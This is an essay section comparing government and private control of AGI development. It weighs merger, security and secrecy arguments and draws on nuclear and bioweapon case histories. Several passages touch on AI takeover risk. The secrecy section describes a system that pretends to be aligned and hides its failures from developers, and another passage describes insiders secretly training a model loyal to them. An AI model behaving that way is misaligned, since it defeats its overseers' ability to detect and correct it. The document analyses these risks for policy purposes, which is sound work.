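Yudkowsky's weakest premise is that people who lack skill in alignment can't recognize it in others. This is too strong where outsiders can see the results of the work, but about right for judgments about systems that nobody can test safely. He is right that a leader who doesn't understand alignment can undo the work of good advisers. Together, these points support a more modest conclusion than his, that officials can delegate much of the work as long as they know enough to notice when their advisers are making claims that nobody has established. A board of experts between the officials and the specialists would help with this, but someone would still have to judge whom to appoint.

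Private projects have the same problems. Yudkowsky expects just as little of any rich person or organization that decides to start a project, and his examples of bad leadership come from the private sector. One is Google co-founder Larry Page, who he says expected AGI to be friendly automatically. Another is Elon Musk, who in 2015 apparently wanted to make the code of superhumanly capable AI public. A chief executive can overrule a safety team as easily as a minister can, and has to choose between the same advisers. In *AI 2027*, the company's leaders hesitate over the same evidence before any official is involved.

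Executives have some advantages over officials. A few, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were AI researchers themselves. Most have worked alongside their technical staff for years, which Graham considers the only reliable way to find out who is good. An official who arrives with a new administration has not had that time and may leave before getting it. But officials usually have no shares in the company and no product to launch, so they have less reason to hurry, at least until national rivalry provides another.

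Governments have so far acted mostly on evidence of dangerous capabilities, which is easier to judge than evidence of alignment. Fortune (2026) reported that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after finding capabilities like those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic's models. A tester can demonstrate a dangerous capability to a layperson, for example by having the model break into a computer, but nobody can demonstrate in that way that the model would never misuse it. Officials' success in judging capabilities is therefore only weak evidence that they could judge alignment.

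The executives' advantage may also shrink. In the summer of 2026, employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement with the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, a smaller AI developer. In the text published by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the signatories warn of a real risk that AI will advance beyond "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and say that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If they are right, executives may understand less and less of what their companies build, and come to depend on their advisers almost as heavily as officials do.

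## Arguments for and against government direction

Officials and executives depend on much the same advisers, so the case for putting a government in charge must rest largely on other matters, such as how many projects there are, who can steal from them and who can remove their leaders. People with very different politics have found these considerations persuasive.

All 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The members wanted Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and they wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Despite the reference to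 the Manhattan Project, these are the powers of a large customer. Neither measure would put an official in charge of a training run or address alignment.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes a similar demand from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act against them. However, the Act does not authorize the government to seize companies, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property.

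In March, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Altman had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he didn't consider this likely on the current trajectory. By April he was arguing against nationalization and for partnerships between companies and the state.

Leopold Aschenbrenner mainly offers a forecast. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps as a joint venture that works for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Dubach (2026) found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that none of this had happened by May. The companies had not merged,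 Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project, though the deadline has not passed. Aschenbrenner also argued that the project would be the only sane option. That claim needs separate support, because even an accurate forecast would not show that the project is a good idea.

### Fewer companies racing, and states racing harder

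A central project would have no American competitor, so it would have less reason to cut safety work. Aschenbrenner expects that developers will at some point want to use part of their lead over China to solve safety problems. Rival companies would have to slow down together, and he thinks at least some would refuse. He doubts that regulation could force them to, because regulators take years to agree on careful standards and the critical period might last only a year.

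The most thorough comparison of one project with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They agree that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside a single project can also race each other and regulation could restrain companies that stay separate. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful. They look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. But customers have at least as much trouble as officials in telling whether a model is aligned.

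The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power could make the race less intense by increasing the American lead, since a country that is far ahead can pause for a while. But a central project might lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas than several competing companies. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And a government that had justified its project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause in the final stage of development, however large its lead.

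Barnett and Scher (2025), researchers at MIRI, are no more hopeful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares an American national project with a continuation of light regulation. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. They think the national project would do better at keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other malicious users, but carry a higher risk of war and of lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are judgments, made by two people who want an international halt to frontier development. They think a national project would make a halt easier in one way, because a government would find it simpler to stop one domestic developer than several.

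Rivals might also respond to a central project with sabotage. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argued that if one state bid for AI dominance, others would stop it with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on its data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and thought the prospect should persuade states not to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also opposes racing but argues that this deterrence could itself lead to military escalation. If projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles.

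The strong security that supporters of a central project want could undermine deterrence between rival states. Barnett and Scher point out that this deterrence needs security strong enough to keep out terrorists, yet weak enough for the states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. A fully secured project could seem more threatening to China than a group of companies with weak security.

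Officials can reduce the number of American competitors without understanding alignment. But they will have to decide which warning signs justify a delay, so to make good use of any time they gain, they need to understand alignment or trust someone who does.

### Five projects or one

An example with invented figures shows how much the number of projects could matter. Suppose that five companies each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster that affects everyone, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all five avoid disaster is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the overall risk is 22.6%. A central project that replaced them would be safer only if its risk was below 22.6%, which means it could be four times as dangerous as any one of the companies and still reduce the overall risk.

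But the companies aren't independent. They hire each other's staff, train models in similar ways and rely on similar tests, so they may all miss the same flaw. Let *s* be the chance that a shared flaw causes a disaster, and *r* the chance that a given company causes one through a mistake of its own. Each company's total risk stays at 5% if (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) = 0.95. The risk from all five together is then 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)⁵, which falls as more of the risk becomes shared. If all of it is shared, five companies are no more dangerous than one, and the central project is safer only if its risk is below 5%.

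Whether the central project can do so depends partly on who runs it. Suppose its risk is 3% under a leader who can judge the evidence about alignment, or can tell which advisers to trust, and 30% under a leader who can do neither. The last column of the table shows how likely the government must be to appoint a good leader for the central project to be the safer choice.

| Chance of disaster from a shared flaw | Overall risk from five companies | Chance of a good leader needed |
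|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.6% | 27% |
| 1% | 19.4% | 39% |
| 2.5% | 14.4% | 58% |
| 4% | 8.9% | 78% |
| 5% | 5% | 93% |

If the companies fail independently, a government that usually picks the wrong person could still reduce the risk by merging them, but if they mostly share the same flaws, it has to pick the right person at least about four times in five. The 3% figure also assumes that a good leader would find and fix some of the shared flaws, since a central project that just adopted the companies' methods would inherit them.

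Other assumptions can move the break-even point as much as shared flaws do. If regulation lowered each company's independent risk from 5% to 2%, the overall risk from five companies would be 9.6%, and the central project would need a risk below that, rather than below 22.6%, to be safer. If the companies' risk stayed at 5% each, but there were also a Chinese project whose risk rose from 5% to 15% because China hurried in response to an American central project, the central project would need a risk below 13.5% to leave the world as safe as before.

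The example leaves out one benefit of several projects, which is that a near miss at one company can warn the rest. It also counts only disasters that affect everyone. Nobody knows the true figures, and people who disagree about a central project may simply be assuming different ones.

### Protecting the model weights

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone requires a government project. In his view, no private company could keep out a foreign intelligence service that made stealing model weights its top priority. Adequate protection would require help from American intelligence agencies, extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work inside sealed facilities, and physical defense of the data centers. He adds that a company's safety precautions would hardly matter after a theft, because the thief could ignore them.

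People inside the companies apparently share some of this pessimism. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably already penetrated their systems and could take whatever it wanted. The measures that might stop it would slow the companies down relative to their competitors. A central project could not use competition with other American developers as an excuse to forgo those measures.

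Forethought agrees that model weights would probably be harder to steal from a single project, other things being equal. The project would have fewer security systems that could fail, have more money to spend on each, and be able to draw on the government's expertise. But it would also be a more valuable target, and rivals might attack it harder and earlier, before its defenses were ready. If it grew large enough, it could even have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger is more likely to keep the weights from minor thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have even more motivation.

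They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies. It could provide the protection itself, or require companies to meet a high standard and leave them to raise the money, which they would have strong commercial reasons to do. This is probably the best reply to Aschenbrenner, because a state could impose everything on his list through oversight and some coercion, without deciding what a company builds.

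A related argument is that government control could limit how many groups get dangerous AI, whether by theft or by their own work. Each additional owner of a system that could overpower everyone else adds another chance of a careless release or a deliberate attack. Governments have some experience of limiting such spread. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed their spread considerably. Controls on missile technology worked less well, and attempts to control cryptography failed. Like cryptography, AI software is easier to copy than a bomb, but training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialized chips, which governments can track. The danger of limiting the spread is that it leaves a few people in control, and they may be the wrong ones.

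The security argument depends least on how well officials understand alignment. The military can guard a data center without knowing whether the model inside is aligned. But defenses against outside attackers will not stop a misaligned model that already has access to the project's code and staff. Defending against such a model is partly an alignment problem, and an experienced security service could easily overlook it.

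### Commercial, political and military motives

Frontier developers have products to sell and investors to satisfy, and Aschenbrenner doubts that startups with these incentives will keep their promises to do whatever safety requires. Ackerman is more critical of them. He points out that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, still works there even though he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Another Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

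Ackerman is less fair about a bill that Anthropic supports. He says it would permit a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, because regulators could block a release only above that threshold. But the threshold limits only the power to block releases, and courts can still hold a company responsible for smaller harms. He reasonably complains, though, that companies are helping to write the rules for their own products.

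Critics of government direction reply that a state has its own motives, which aren't obviously safer. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that under any form of nationalization, including shareholdings, officials would decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get developed. He thinks competition helps discover which ideas work, and that political decisions are a poor substitute. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, also mentions the danger that state ownership would politicize decisions about AI.

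Thierer's argument is strong where customers can see what they are getting. If one company's model writes worse code, people will buy another, and no official needs to intervene. But misalignment could stay hidden until a system is powerful, and it could mainly harm people who never bought the product. Markets are much worse at discovering faults of either kind.

Military motives are more worrying for safety. The national project that Barnett and Scher describe would aim to turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries. That aim would put the project under time pressure, and its leaders might see a delay for safety as helping the enemy, much as an executive sees it as helping a competitor. They would also want to use the system for purposes that a company might refuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, was partly about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

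Replacing an executive with an official exchanges one source of bias for another. Whether this leads to more caution depends on how dangerous officials believe a misaligned system would be to their own country. Officials who understood that such a system wouldn't win a war for anyone would have a strong selfish reason to be careful. Removing the profit motive doesn't help much if officials don't understand this.

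### Democratic control and concentrated power

Aschenbrenner finds it obvious that a chief executive should not have sole command of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expects it to be the most powerful military weapon, and democracies long ago decided that elected governments should control the military. The constitutions, courts and habits that restrain governments have lasted for centuries, while the special arrangements that AI companies invented to restrain themselves, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He notes that Americans don't keep their government's nuclear weapons in check by giving nuclear arsenals to private companies.

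Altman has made a version of this argument too. Kahn quotes him as saying he is terrified of AI companies that act as if they had more power than the government. He was surprised that so many of OpenAI's critics would rather trust unelected executives than officials who answer to Congress and the voters. He also said he would be terrified of a government that decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks a limited public stake could give the companies some of the legitimacy they lack, without the government running them.

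Forethought leans against a central project mainly because it would concentrate power. With no competitors, the project would hold more resources than any single company does now, and few outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, if only because the president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Hadshar and Davidson fear that a small group could use these advantages to seize permanent control of the country.

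A government could try to prevent this through the project's design. It could let many companies adapt the central model and compete to sell it, or forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough, and they asked what would make the project respect its limits once it had enormous power. A central project could stop selling its best model just by changing its policy, whereas a company that did so would lose customers to a rival.

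*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which favors a national effort, accepts that traditional checks and balances were not designed for such an effort. It proposes safeguards like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could control the technology alone. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

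Aschenbrenner's own reasoning also counts against him here. He lists generals' refusal to follow illegal orders as one safeguard. But he also thinks that a company's chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president might likewise no longer need generals. Traditional safeguards work largely because a government needs many people to carry out its orders, and a central project could remove that need.

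Solving alignment would not stop someone from using AI to seize power, because an aligned system would serve a usurper as faithfully as anyone else. Officials' technical knowledge matters to this risk only because a few insiders could secretly train a model to be loyal to them. Finding such a loyalty takes the same skills as finding any other hidden aim, and a central project would leave fewer outsiders able to look for it.

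### Resources, speed and expertise

A state can pay for data centers on a scale few companies can afford, protect those data centers, and make suppliers give them priority. It also has more authority than any company to negotiate with other states. Aschenbrenner wants a government project partly because he thinks only a government could build an alliance of democracies around AI and enforce limits on everyone else.

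Aschenbrenner does not expect government direction to go smoothly. In his account of the atomic bomb, American officials formed a uranium committee after Einstein's letter of 1939 and then did very little. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and his colleague Leo Szilard believed that official slowness delayed the work by at least a year. When British experts concluded in 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the committee ignored their report for months. Aschenbrenner expects the same pattern with AI, followed by a sudden, enormous effort like the response to Covid in March 2020. He therefore wants the government to start early, to give it a couple of years to educate its officials and organize the merger before it faces the hardest decisions.

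Bureaucracy could slow a government project down, but that wouldn't necessarily make it less safe. A project that took an extra year might use some of it to find out what was wrong with its models. It could also waste the year on procurement and then rush the testing to catch up. Barnett and Scher include two forms of misalignment among the ways a national project could fail. Alignment might be too hard for anyone, or it might be easy and the project might still fail because it hurried.

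If a central project absorbed the companies, the usual complaint about weak government expertise would apply mainly to its leadership. The project would employ mostly the same researchers as before, provided they were willing to join, but an official would replace an executive who knew them well.

Aschenbrenner gives an example of the decision an official would face. In his scenario, the alignment tests are ambiguous, and there are signs that the next system may go wrong. A three-month delay would give the staff more confidence, but intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He isn't confident that a government would handle this competently, but he thinks leaving it to startups is close to praying for the best.

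In this situation, a minister probably has better access to the intelligence about China than a chief executive, and more experience of weighing such reports. But the decision also depends on how much the ambiguous tests mean, and the official can only rely on advisers to judge that. More money and authority don't make the tests less ambiguous. This argument for government direction therefore depends more than any other on whether officials can judge alignment evidence or choose people who can.

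### Secrecy

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues that a project that hides its work from China also hides it from most of the people who could find its mistakes. He applies this argument to both private and public projects, but a central project would probably be more secretive.

He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it appeared internally. He expects leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, because they fear public alarm, competitors and anyone who might shut them down. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the latest system was aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously.

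Some of those decisions would be very hard. For example, a system might behave well, but it may be pretending. The staff might propose retraining it so that they could monitor its thinking, but this would take time and money, produce a weaker system and perhaps not work. Or the government and the company might disagree, and someone would have to decide which of them the system should obey. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, when physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued and decided it was safe. He expects equally serious arguments about AGI, with fewer calculations and more speculation.

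He doesn't think the White House would correct the project's mistakes. The president lacks the expertise to evaluate a safety case and would hesitate to consult many outside specialists, since any of them might leak. Government involvement could even make warnings less effective. If a company hasn't told the president about a danger and an employee reveals it, the president may shut the project down, but the same employee looks like a traitor if the president has been part of the secret from the beginning.

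Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that its overseers believe is aligned. Developers can find and fix many failures because the system doesn't resist. But some failures may cause a system to hide them from its developers. He argues that a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its developers and has wide access. A few dozen busy people are more likely to miss such a failure than several thousand people with different methods and no stake in the schedule.

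His remedy is for developers to keep the weights secret but publish the evidence. A developer would report what its best internal systems can do and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to them. It would also publish a safety case and let its staff criticize it in public without prior approval. He estimates that this would bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to the safety case. The same few leaders would still make the decisions, but they would hear from a much wider range of people first.

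Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind when he decided that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects China to learn most of what matters through spying. The Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress, but Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. An outline of a safety case would give Chinese intelligence little new or useful information.

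This reply works less well for other American companies, which don't have spies as the Soviet Union did and might learn a good deal from a competitor's disclosures. A central project would avoid this problem because it would have no domestic competitors. Foreign developers would remain a problem, since anyone with enough access to a model can use its answers to train another.

People who agree about the danger also disagree about secrecy. One of Yudkowsky's conditions for an adequate project was that discoveries stay within a trusted group. He is mainly concerned with knowledge that would help others build AGI, while Kokotajlo is concerned with evidence about whether a particular system is safe, so a project could in principle satisfy both. In practice, a good account of how researchers found a flaw often includes how the developers trained the model. Someone has to decide what to disclose,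 and security officials would tend to favor secrecy.

One objection to a central project is that, if it is secret, it provides few independent critics. This objection is the most closely connected to officials' ability to judge alignment. Officials who can't evaluate a safety case themselves need many such critics, so they lose more by keeping outsiders away than officials who can.

### Forethought's verdict, and what would change it

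Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether one project would be better than several, and that no one should be very confident it would be. Their best guess is that it would be worse, because it would concentrate power. They expect a merger to make China speed up and try harder to steal the weights, and so to do little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover or improve America's chance of reaching AGI first. They also expect that regulation would remove much of the harm from racing between Western companies, and that the government could protect several companies well enough.

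They name seven ways in which Forethought's guess could be wrong:

- Perhaps only a central project can be secure enough.
- Regulation may fail to restrain racing between companies, since good regulation is difficult, especially in so young a field.
- China may speed up less than they expect, because it lacks computing power or because the American merger goes surprisingly well. The American lead would then grow, and the race would ease.
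- Someone may design reliable ways to make a central project share its AI and to prevent a coup.
- The dangers of AI takeover and of spreading weapons may be so great that they outweigh the danger of concentrated power.
- A really good central project may become politically achievable, or the achievable arrangements for several projects may all be bad.
- Centralization may be more or less inevitable.

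The fifth possibility depends on how hard alignment is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people who work on the problem put it. A higher estimate makes preventing takeover more important, but it doesn't automatically favor a central project. Barnett and Scher are far more pessimistic about alignment, yet they think the risk of losing control is at least as high under a national project as under light regulation, and they would rather stop development. A pessimist has reason to prefer a central project only if it is more likely than companies to delay or halt dangerous work, which depends on its leaders.

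In an appendix, Hadshar and Davidson answer the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the revenue and both make a profit. Hadshar and Davidson take seriously the possibility that a leading company might automate its research and pull too far ahead to catch. But the government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. The government will surely want to be heavily involved, but contracts and partnerships would allow that without merging projects.

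Events since 2024 fit their view slightly better than Aschenbrenner's. Governments have become more involved without creating a central project, but *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* still lists his prediction as open.

Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad central project is much larger than the difference between one project and several. A central project could be an unaccountable monopoly run by a few people with influence in the government, or it could have strong limits on its power and share its technology widely. Several companies could work under rules that prevent dangerous behavior, or under rules that waste safety researchers' time and prevent nothing. They add that the good versions are probably correlated, since both need a competent government. Someone who doubts that officials could run an AGI project therefore has some reason to doubt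 that they could regulate five of them, although regulators, unlike project leaders, can leave many of the technical decisions to the companies.

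## Case histories of hazardous technology under state and expert command

Governments have run dangerous technical projects before, some of them well. The people in charge included an army construction officer and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, so the histories give some idea of how much a leader's knowledge matters when others warn of danger. They are less useful for judging whether companies would have done better, because few of these projects had a private rival and many relied on private contractors.

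### An engineer in charge of physicists

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had been overseeing the construction of the Pentagon, took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. He had studied at MIT for two years and finished fourth of 226 in his class at West Point, but he was not a nuclear physicist. His biographer Norris thinks the project would have taken longer without him and might have failed. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) calls his appointment a major turning point.

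Lyman Briggs, a physicist and the director of the National Bureau of Standards, had led the American effort before that as chairman of the slow-moving uranium committee. He was better qualified than Groves to understand the British report on the bomb, but he did nothing with it and kept it from his own scientists for five months. The government spent about $15 million in the three years before it made a major commitment, and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

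Groves's skills suited most of the work. Separating uranium isotopes took about 60% of the budget, and it mostly meant building and running enormous factories. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the organization to a large construction company. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves understood the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical components.

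He could also avoid scientific choices that he wasn't able to make himself. The project pursued two types of bomb and several methods of separating uranium at once, rather than betting on the most promising route. The two types of bomb were ready within three days of each other. A rich government could likewise pay for several rival approaches to alignment without knowing which was right. But this doesn't help a project decide whether to deploy a particular model, because it can't both deploy the model and hold it back.

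### Igniting the atmosphere

The project's most alarming safety question came up in the summer of 1942, shortly before Groves arrived. Edward Teller, one of a small group of physicists meeting at Berkeley, realized that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything before it on earth. He wondered whether the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer took this to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

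Such a fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. The physicists compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. In a secret 1946 account of the argument, they chose assumptions that overstated the danger wherever they lacked data, for example that nitrogen nuclei react much more readily than seemed likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the worst temperature, they were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they still wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

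In practice, the scientists settled among themselves whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Groves couldn't check their reasoning, and the evening before the first test in July 1945, he was annoyed to find Enrico Fermi taking bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported, after interviewing Compton, that he would have stopped the work if the odds of catastrophe had been worse than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculation, answered years later that ignition was impossible and that probability had nothing to do with it. If Compton had such a limit, there is no sign that an elected official approved it.

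In Germany, a similar worry did reach the head of government. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with certainty, but Speer never got a final answer. According to Speer, Hitler did not like the idea that the earth might turn into a glowing star under his rule, but he occasionally joked about it.

Ord gives the American scientists credit for checking the ignition risk, but not for the conditions they worked in. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and they badly wanted their country to have the bomb. He compares their calculation with one that went wrong, for the Castle Bravo test in 1954. Los Alamos expected a yield of 5 megatons, but the explosion was three times as large. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute no energy, and it contributed more than the other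 form. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had spent longer on this calculation than the Berkeley group had spent on ignition, and they knew more about the reactions involved.

Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition argument should have been below 1%, and that Bravo makes it hard to believe it was. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently, while a red team looked for the strongest reasons to stop. Groves could have ordered both without learning any nuclear physics.

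### Secrecy and the first criticality deaths

Groves wanted staff to know their own jobs thoroughly and nothing else, as he explains in the memoir excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025). This nearly caused an accident at the uranium enrichment plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, officials at one plant lacked up-to-date information on how to avoid an accidental chain reaction, so in 1944 Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman to explain it.

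In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls that the army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and thought smaller amounts were safe. It didn't know that water slows neutrons down, and that slow neutrons can sustain a chain reaction in far less uranium. Workers at one plant handled tanks of uranium solution without knowing what it was for. Oppenheimer had told Feynman to say, if he met resistance, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for safety at the plant unless its staff learned how the danger arose. The officer in charge thought for about five minutes and agreed.

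That officer made a good decision about physics he didn't understand. It helped that the specialists all agreed and that one of them had been inside the plant. He could also act on their refusal to vouch for the plant without following their argument.

Specialists at Los Alamos were less careful with their own safety. They studied how close a plutonium core was to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by surrounding it with materials that reflected neutrons back into it. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was doing this alone at night, against the rules, when he dropped a tungsten carbide brick onto the core. He died of radiation sickness 25 days later. Nine months after the accident, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core. He had removed the spacers meant to keep two metal half-shells apart and was using a screwdriver instead. The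 screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

Slotin probably knew as much about these experiments as anyone alive, and Fermi had reportedly warned him that he wouldn't last a year if he carried on like that. After his death the laboratory stopped assembling critical masses by hand and had its staff work by remote control from a distance, though nobody had needed new physics to see that this would be safer.

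### An agency that promoted and regulated reactors

In 1947 a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the bomb program. A 1954 law also made it responsible for encouraging private nuclear power and making sure the plants were safe. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had led the team that first isolated plutonium, chaired the commission from 1961 to 1971, so technical ignorance at the top is unlikely to explain what went wrong.

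In 1957 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission published a study by its Brookhaven laboratory, which estimated that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Brookhaven's staff revisited the question in 1964 and 1965, when reactors were becoming much larger, and raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths. The commission did not publish the new work until 1973, under pressure from critics. Both studies estimated how bad an accident could be, not how likely it was, and most reactor engineers considered such an accident extremely improbable. But the commission withheld the higher estimate while it was asking towns to accept the plants.

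A dispute over emergency cooling showed the conflict more clearly. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a plant that loses its normal cooling water needs another supply quickly. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped before it could cool the simulated core. Engineers disagreed about what this meant for real reactors. The commission adopted interim standards anyway, then held long public hearings, where several specialists from its own laboratories admitted that they doubted the standards.

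Milton Shaw, the official in charge of reactor development and an accomplished engineer, took money from safety research on ordinary reactors to fund a new type, the breeder reactor. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge laboratory and kept raising safety problems, lost his job. By his account, Congressman Chet Holifield had told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy.

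Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the nuclear industry has often called too cautious. Many people at the old commission understood the cooling problem, but their budgets and careers depended on officials who wanted reactors built. Staff who test models for a central AI project would be in the same position if the project's head had promised the president to beat China.

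### Rocky Flats and Sverdlovsk

The commission licensed private reactors, but it owned the weapons plants it policed and could classify the evidence about them. At Rocky Flats, near Denver, contractors made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons from 1952. Fires in 1957 and 1969 burned plutonium inside the buildings. After the second fire, Edward Martell, a chemist at a research center in nearby Boulder, suspected that some had escaped, and he found plutonium in soil he collected outside the fence. The commission confirmed this but traced most of the contamination to drums of waste oil that had been leaking outdoors for years, rather than to the fires. Unlike the people living downwind, the plant's managers had known about the leaks.

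Federal officials maintained for years that hazardous waste law did not cover nuclear weapons plants, until a court ruled against them in a 1984 case about Oak Ridge. In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a government-owned weapons plant. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The cleanup took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

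Some of the secrecy had little to do with the Soviet Union. A 1947 Atomic Energy Commission memo advised against releasing documents on radiation experiments with people if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Officials who can classify embarrassing documents will be tempted to do so, and in an AI project many of those documents would also contain sensitive information.

A worse case occurred in the Soviet Union in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the Soviet bioweapons program, heard that a worker had removed a clogged filter and left a note, and that the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. His account is secondhand, but there is little doubt that the laboratory's commanders were qualified to understand the danger of a missing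 filter.

The doctors treating the victims didn't know they were dealing with an airborne weapon. Officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, considered the meat story plausible when Soviet officials presented it in the 1980s. He changed his mind after he was able to investigate in Russia. In 1994, he and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. By then, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local party chief in 1979, had admitted that the military was responsible.

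Companies also hide accidents, but they don't have the power to send secret police into a hospital. The case also suggests that outside experts can contribute little without access. Meselson was as good a judge as anyone, and the available evidence still misled him for years.

### Rickover's reactors

The US Navy's nuclear reactor program is the best evidence that a state can handle a dangerous technology safely for a long time. Admiral Hyman Rickover, an electrical engineer who went to Oak Ridge in 1946 to learn about nuclear power, ran the program from the late 1940s until 1982. Its first submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. By the Navy's account, its reactors have since run for thousands of reactor-years without an accident that harmed the public.

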